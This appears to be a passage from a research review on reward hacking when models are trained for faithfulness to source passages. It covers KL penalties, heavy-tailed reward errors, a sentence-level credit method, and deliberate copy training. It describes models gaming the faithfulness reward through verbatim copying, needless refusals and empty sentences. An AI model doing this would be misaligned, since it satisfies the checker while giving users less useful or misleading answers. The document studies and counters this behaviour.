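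Researchers have compared several KL penalty weights on general instructions, with conflicting results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from 0 to 9 given by a language model. They tried weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and reward hacking was similar at every weight when a stronger model graded the results. But when Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 for a 2-billion-parameter model, the reward fell and the answers won more comparisons. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also found that a KL penalty worked fairly well once its weight had been tuned, though another method usually did better. None of these experiments measured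 copying, so settling the question for answers from passages would require a similar comparison with a faithfulness reward.

The penalty also has general limits. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it limits the damage a flawed reward can do but leaves the flaw in place. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) adds that a KL penalty holds a model to its original mix of accepted outputs, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, the original mix was clearly better than the result of plain GRPO, but a penalty that preserves a copy share of 39 percent cannot teach the model to copy less.

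### Rewards with extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely for some rewards. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the output's true quality and X is the error. This can happen when X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

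The proof takes the original model and changes only how often it produces outputs with a reward above some high threshold t. If their total probability rises from q to c/t, they add about c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is then approximately

(c/t) × log( (c/t)/q )

The table shows this calculation for c = 10 with two invented reward distributions. The chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for the heavy-tailed distribution and e⁻ᵗ for the light-tailed one.

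| Threshold t | New probability c/t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0025 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, raising the threshold makes the divergence almost vanish, while the average reward still rises by at least about 10. At the higher threshold, the model behaves as before in 99.99 percent of cases, so its true quality has hardly changed. With the light tail, the same gain in reward always requires a divergence of about 10, which the penalty can discourage.

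Pham and colleagues cite this result as a reason to distrust KL penalties, but it does not explain what happened to their models. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, and a share of supported sentences is bounded between 0 and 1. They also tested two open reward models, whose rewards were consistent with light tails.

Their point about independence fits the ASQA experiment better. Even with light-tailed errors, their guarantee that a KL-penalised model will improve holds only if the errors are independent of true quality. In this experiment they are not, because a needless refusal or an empty sentence earns a high reward by saying so little, which also makes it useless to the reader.

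Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the heavy-tailed case in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* by raising the size of a reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but makes high scores extreme. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Results were steadier with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises outputs that have become many times more likely than before. Rényi divergence would probably do little against copying, because Qwen3.5-9B already copied 39 percent of its words before training, and a behaviour that common can become dominant without a large jump in probability.

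### Crediting only what the model wrote

Pham and colleagues propose changing the reward itself, with a method they call authored-sentence credit (ASC). It gives each sentence a credit between 0 and 1, based on three tests:

- The sentence must not be copied.
- It must not be empty, so the checker must reject it when it sees only the question.
- The passages must support it, with a checker probability p above 0.5.

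A sentence that fails any test gets 0. One that passes all three gets

r = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

The credit is 0.58 when the checker gives p = 0.75, 0.85 at p = 0.9, and 1 at p = 1. A model therefore gets more credit for making a barely acceptable sentence clearer, while a pass-or-fail score would stay the same.

The method also changes the comparison. GRPO compares whole answers, whereas ASC compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group's answers to the same question. With μ and σ now taken over the credits of those sentences, a sentence's advantage is (r − μ)/σ. If every supported authored sentence in the earlier two-answer example gets full credit, the advantages are:

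| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, two supported authored sentences | +1 | +0.7 |
| First answer, copied sentence | +1 | −1.4 |
| Second answer, two supported authored sentences | −1 | +0.7 |
| Second answer, unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.4 |

A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group, so the sentences around it never cause training to make it more likely. The same is true of a refusal that the checker finds empty or unsupported.

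### Results

Gemma-4-31B checked whether the passages supported each authored sentence, and MiniCheck-Flan-T5, a smaller checker, counted the supported ones in each answer. Neither model was used in training. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

| Model | Unsupported authored sentences, before | After ASC | Supported authored sentences per answer, before | After ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
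| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% | 5.4% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 10.9% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC reduced the error rate by a median of 38 percent and increased supported authored sentences by a median of 46 percent. Copying fell in every combination. The error rate alone would not have distinguished ASC from the other rewards, which lowered it by a median of 31 to 36 percent, mostly with more copying, more refusals, emptier sentences or shorter answers.

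The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B with parts of the method removed. Without the copy test, the average copy share was 33.3 percent instead of 22.2, higher than it was before training. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA, a dataset of questions written by specialists, rose from 3.7 to 7.5 percent. When the researchers kept the sentence credits but gave each whole answer a single advantage, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences, but its error rate rose on four of the five datasets.

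Human annotators also found an improvement. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they judged one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from after, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2 percent of the earlier sentences unsupported and 24.8 percent of the later ones, a reduction of about a quarter. Gemma's figures for the same model and dataset imply a reduction of 38 percent, but with 250 pairs, the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

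The gains were less visible in whole answers. Gemma and a second judging model, Mistral-Small-3.2, each rated the new answers about equal to those from before training, with win rates of 51.0 and 49.1 percent. Human annotators preferred the new answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the old ones in 12, which is too few to be sure of a difference. Exact match for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA fell slightly, from 45.5 to 44.9 percent, so the extra supported sentences evidently added few of the facts needed to answer the questions.

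### Close paraphrase and missing refusals

The copy test compares only words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. The bridge notice from the start reads, "The council will close the harbour bridge on 3 May for nine weeks while crews replace its cables." A model could write, "The council will shut the harbour bridge from 3 May for nine weeks as crews replace its cables." Only three of the 18 words are new, but the longest shared run, "3 May for nine weeks", is five words long. The sentence passes because its copy share is 5/18, or 28 percent.

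The trained models made little use of the copying loophole. They wrote fewer near-copies than before training in 17 of the 20 combinations. But training lasted only 922 steps, and every ASC run used a KL weight of 0.04, so nobody has tested the method at greater alignment strength. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, and a larger one might learn to exploit the loophole sooner.

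A more immediate problem is that models trained with ASC refuse less often, even when the passages hold no answer. Gemma found the answer in the passages for only about a quarter of the ELI5 questions, yet Qwen3.5-9B refused 0.3 percent of the questions after training. Across all models and datasets, models trained with ASC answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused. Gemma judged only 5.5 percent of the authored sentences in those answers unsupported, but still rated the refusal better in most comparisons. This is probably because the sentences were faithful to the passages but did not answer the question, and none of the three tests checks whether they do. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a reward for justified refusals.

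ASC also doesn't suit users who want exact quotations, because it gives copied sentences no credit, however useful they are. Pham and colleagues say that plain faithfulness rewards already serve these users, but copying under such a reward can leave out much of what the user asked for, as Qwen's 14-word answers did.

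## Copying on purpose: when quotation is what the user needs

A lawyer who asks what a lease says about ending it early usually wants the clause itself, because a small change of wording could change its meaning. Copying was an unwanted result of the reward in Pham and colleagues' experiments, but it is what this user needs. Long and colleagues train models to copy on purpose. They argue that copying avoids the errors that paraphrasing can introduce, and that a copied sentence is its own evidence because a reader can find it in the source without a separate citation.

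### From a correlation to an experiment

Long and colleagues started from the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which has six models' answers to 839 questions, with the hallucinated words marked. The models with higher copy coverage and density had fewer hallucinations.

Six models are too few to show that copying was the reason. They differ in size and training, and a better model might both choose quotations well and invent less. Comparing copied and authored sentences from the same model, as Pham and colleagues did, removes that problem but leaves another. A model may copy mostly when a passage states the answer outright, and write its own sentences when it has to combine facts, which is harder. It is more informative to make a model copy and see what changes, and Long and colleagues did this with three kinds of prompt:

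- CP-Order has the model pick out relevant sentences from the source and put them in a sensible order, adding nothing.
- CP-Link also lets it write linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- CP-Refine has one copy of the model write an answer and another suggest changes, for up to five rounds, until the answer copies enough.

For CP-Refine, "enough" means a score of at least 0.99 on a formula that combines copy coverage κ and copy density δ:

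0.6κ + min( δ^(1/4)/4, 0.4 )

To reach 0.99, an answer needs coverage of at least 98 percent and a density of about 6 or more, so even the loosest method targets nearly complete copying.

The table shows averages over three datasets for the smallest and largest of four models. Support is the average score from two support checkers. Perplexity measures how hard the words are for GPT-2, another language model, to predict. Lower values suggest smoother text.

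| Prompt | Mistral 7B: support | Perplexity | DeepSeek-V3: support | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the source | 77.6 | 26.8 | 71.9 | 42.6 |
| Answer with citations | 60.5 | 18.8 | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| CP-Order | 87.7 | 47.3 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| CP-Link | 89.3 | 52.8 | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| CP-Refine | 87.3 | 21.0 | 88.9 | 26.1 |

All three prompts raised support, though some of the gain is probably because checkers favor copied wording. The two strictest prompts made Mistral's answers much less fluent. On RAGTruth, the answers' perplexity rose from 19.5 to 65.6 with CP-Order and to 73.3 with CP-Link. CP-Refine kept most of the gain in support with little or no loss of fluency.

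The linking sentences in CP-Link did a lot of harm for their length. Even though each copied sentence may be faithful, joining two of them with "therefore" adds a new claim. A language model compared the answers in pairs for false connections between facts. For answers from the three larger models, it rated CP-Link worst of the five prompts in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

### Training on 365 questions

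Long and colleagues next used such answers to train smaller models with DPO. DeepSeek-V3 answered 365 questions in six ways, three with copying and three without. Filters removed answers that were poorly supported, hard to read or irrelevant, and a language model ranked the rest. When the researchers knew the correct answer, they added it to the end of the best copying response and added wrong answers to the other copying responses. Each question gave about five training pairs.

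The main test was the counterfactual part of the FaithEval benchmark, whose passages contradict common knowledge. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B after different kinds of training. ConFiQA is a second set of questions with altered facts, and its figures are averages over three subsets.

| Method | Training questions | FaithEval | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy training | 365 | 92.8% | 83.8% |
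| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2% | 89.8% |
| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5% | 77.1% |

The 12.6-point lead on FaithEval is less surprising given that 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval itself. Long and colleagues tested on the other 759 questions, but those have the same format and the same kind of false passage. Context-DPO was trained on ConFiQA and scored best there. Copy training beat ParamMute on ConFiQA even though neither was trained on it, so some of what the model learned carries over.

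When the researchers left out the added answers, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. It also fell, but by less, when they kept the added answers and trained on responses without deliberate copying. CoCoLex, a decoding method for legal text, shows that copying alone is not enough. Its answers had a median coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50, compared with 0.84 and 10 after copy training, but 17.9 percent of them contained the expected answer, compared with 37.2 percent after copy training.

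The training also helped when the passages were true. Averaged over three models and several datasets, accuracy rose from 90.3 to 95.7 percent. On medical questions, most of the benefit came where the evidence was clear. If no sentence in the source settles the question, the model has nothing suitable to copy. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.5 to 86.9 percent on questions whose answers experts had readily agreed on, but only from 48.9 to 51.3 percent on those where the experts had first disagreed.

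### When the passage is false

For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) created the counterfactual passages by having a language model invent evidence for wrong answers to school science questions. One passage describes the magnetic properties of wood. When asked why a tree branch floats on water, a model is scored as correct if it answers that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o scores 47.5 percent on this part of the benchmark, well below many smaller models.

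The answer "wood is buoyant" counts as wrong under this measure, even though it is true. The instructions tell the model to use only the passage, so the test is a fair measure of faithfulness. But a high score does not show that a model is safer to use with passages from the web, some of which will be false. *RECALL*, another benchmark, has the opposite aim of testing whether models can tell that false information they are given is unreliable. Copy training would probably make a model worse at that. Long and colleagues' analysis suggests that the training mainly lowered the model's confidence in what it already knew and barely changed how it represented the passage. Their ethics statement warns that such a model may reproduce errors in its source.

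FaithEval has two other parts, which seem closer to what most users need. In one, the passage lacks the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". For example, the passage gives the share of Dallas commuters who carpooled in 2015, but the question is about 2009. In the other, two documents disagree, for instance about the name of the tiger in *Life of Pi*, and the model should report the conflict. *Thomson* (2026) uses only these two parts and notes that both match legal practice, where case materials are often incomplete or contradictory. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) includes the first in its definition of a faithful model, which answers when the passage is sufficient and declines when the key information is missing. Long and colleagues did not test either part, and they acknowledge that their method assumes the passage contains the answer and may struggle when it doesn't.

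### How copied sentences mislead

A set of quotations can mislead even when the source is true. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, produced by sixteen systems that used only sentences or parts of sentences from the articles. Four annotators found at least one of five types of problem in 30.3 percent of them.

| Problem | Share of summaries | Example |
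|---|---|---|
| A word refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | "That's why" a team will collect rubbish on Everest now follows a sentence about climbers who fail to reach the top |
| A word has no clear reference | 15.4% | "Its website" could belong to the gas company or to the regulator that fined it |
| Text joins up falsely | 1.1% | Two fragments together suggest that 200 climbers died cleaning up rubbish |
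| A connection is left hanging | 10.7% | A summary opens with "But", and nothing comes before it |
| Otherwise misleading | 4.9% | A report of a steak-eating contest mentions the football players and wrestlers but omits the woman who beat them |

Only wrong references and false joins give a summary a meaning that the article does not support, so at most 5 percent of the summaries contained a hallucination in the usual sense. Most of the others were confusing, and a few gave a false impression by leaving things out. Zhang and colleagues cite studies that found 30 to 42 percent of rewritten summaries of the same kind of article to be unfaithful, mostly under narrower definitions. Copying therefore reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them.

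The choice of sentences made a large difference. Summaries made of an article's first three sentences had the fewest types of problem, an average of 0.05 per summary, because those sentences were written to be read together. The worst system, which joined whichever fragments best matched the human-written summary, averaged 1.04.

A reward based on a support checker would do little to prevent these errors. Three checkers designed for rewritten summaries correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.17) with the number of problems people found. Newer checkers are better in general, but any checker that judges sentences one at a time will pass a copied sentence regardless of what comes before it. Copying slightly less sometimes fixes the error. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that replaced misleading words such as "that" with what they referred to in the article, and it repaired 16 of 28 cases.

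### Closer citation, less useful answers

Copying also has a drawback when the copied text doesn't answer the question. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge four search engines' answers to 1,450 queries and rate their usefulness from 1 to 5. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Overlap is the BLEU score between an answer's sentences and the supporting text.

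| Search engine | Citation precision | Usefulness | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Citation precision and usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this, because copied text nearly always matches its citation but may be irrelevant to the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

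That is a plausible account of Bing Chat, but four engines are weak evidence for a general rule. The usefulness scores span less than a third of a point, and YouChat copied more than Perplexity yet had lower precision and a higher rating. People rated YouChat the most useful even though citations fully supported only 11.1 percent of its sentences. They scored usefulness before they checked the citations, so unsupported claims that sounded helpful could have raised an answer's rating.

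Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) later varied the amount of rewriting more directly. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, they had GPT-4 answer questions with quotations from sources, then paraphrase those answers, condense them, or add to them. People found the freer answers more useful. Condensed answers averaged 33 words, compared with 57 for quoted ones, and could draw a conclusion that the quotations only implied. But people took over 40 percent longer to check a sentence against its source when it was only paraphrased than when it was quoted, and up to three times as long to check the freest answers.

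Quotation marks and links helped a lot here. In a sample of 1,383 citations in quoted answers, Worledge and colleagues found only three errors, all quotations taken out of context. One was a statement about Indian property law that the source had listed as an option in a multiple-choice question. This count is not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 30 percent, because it measures whether a citation supports something in its sentence, not whether the whole text misleads.

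### A test for reward hacking

The copy rate alone can't show whether copying is reward hacking. Three questions can:

- Did the task ask for rewriting?
- As the reward rises, do independent measures of usefulness fall?
- Do the sentences that the model writes itself become more reliable?

A verbatim copy is faithful to the source, but it fails a task that calls for rewriting. Pham and colleagues prompted the model to answer in its own words, while Long and colleagues prompted for copying, so the same output would fail in the first study and succeed in the second. Some instructions, such as those OpenAI gave its labellers in 2019, don't specify whether to copy or rewrite, and the output then has to be judged by how useful it is.

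The measure of usefulness must not come from the checker that supplies the reward. It should also account for how well the source supports the answer, or poorly supported answers like YouChat's will score well. Pham and colleagues used several such measures. Training with the share of supported sentences as the reward, plus a KL penalty, raised the average reward from 83.5 to 92.7 across their four models and five datasets. Coverage of the reference answers fell from 45.0 to 42.0 percent, and two judging models preferred the new answers in only about 43 percent of comparisons. But a lower rating is not always a sign of reward hacking. A lawyer may accept a clumsy answer that is quick to check, so the measure for that user should include checking time.

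The reliability of the sentences a model writes itself, rather than copies, shows whether it has learned to support its claims or only to avoid making them. The comparison with authored-sentence credit showed that the error rate means little without the number of supported sentences. Authored-sentence credit also reduced the number of unsupported authored sentences per answer in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

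A model probably should not fail the test only because its own sentences do not improve. If it quotes more often where a quotation is enough, and writes as reliably as before elsewhere, its users are better off. But training with the reward has then not made its own writing more faithful, which will matter when a user asks for an explanation.

By this test, Long and colleagues' model is not hacking its reward. Copying was the stated aim, and accuracy rose on true passages as well as false ones. The evidence is incomplete, however, because nobody asked readers whether the answers were useful, and nobody separately scored the sentences the model wrote itself.

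### A lease, a news story and a medical record

Suppose a lawyer asks for the exact terms of a lease that reads, "The tenant may leave on one month's notice. This does not apply in the first year." Copying is right here, but a model that quotes only the first sentence would mislead a tenant in the third month and still get full marks from a support checker. If a reward encouraged this, dropping the exception would be reward hacking. A useful measure would therefore check whether the quotation includes every condition that applies. The model's own sentences matter less, but any that link the clauses need checking. Worledge and colleagues also recommend quotation for legal research, as long as the lawyers draw the conclusions themselves.

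Someone who asks for a news summary wants something shorter, not necessarily new wording. Copying the article's opening sentences can serve the reader well, as the careful labellers' ratings in OpenAI's 2020 study showed. Copying sentences from all over the article is riskier because they may refer to things the summary leaves out. If the reward keeps rising while readers learn less about the main events, the model is hacking the reward. If readers do equally well with copied and rewritten summaries, there is little reason to object to copying, unless they asked for a single sentence that combines facts from across the story.

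A patient who asks for a plain-language explanation of a medical record is asking for it to be rewritten, since even an accurate record can be useless to someone who does not know its terms. When Worledge and colleagues requested answers suitable for a third-grader, 39 of 141 quoted answers fell short of the top rating for usefulness, about 28 of them because of unsuitable style. Copying the record here would be reward hacking, even if every sentence passed the checker. This is also the case where the model's own sentences most need to be reliable, because they make up nearly the whole answer and the patient is poorly placed to check them. A few details, such as a drug's name and dose, should still match the record exactly. Worledge and colleagues recommend paraphrased or condensed answers with citations for this task, and say that experts still need to check them.
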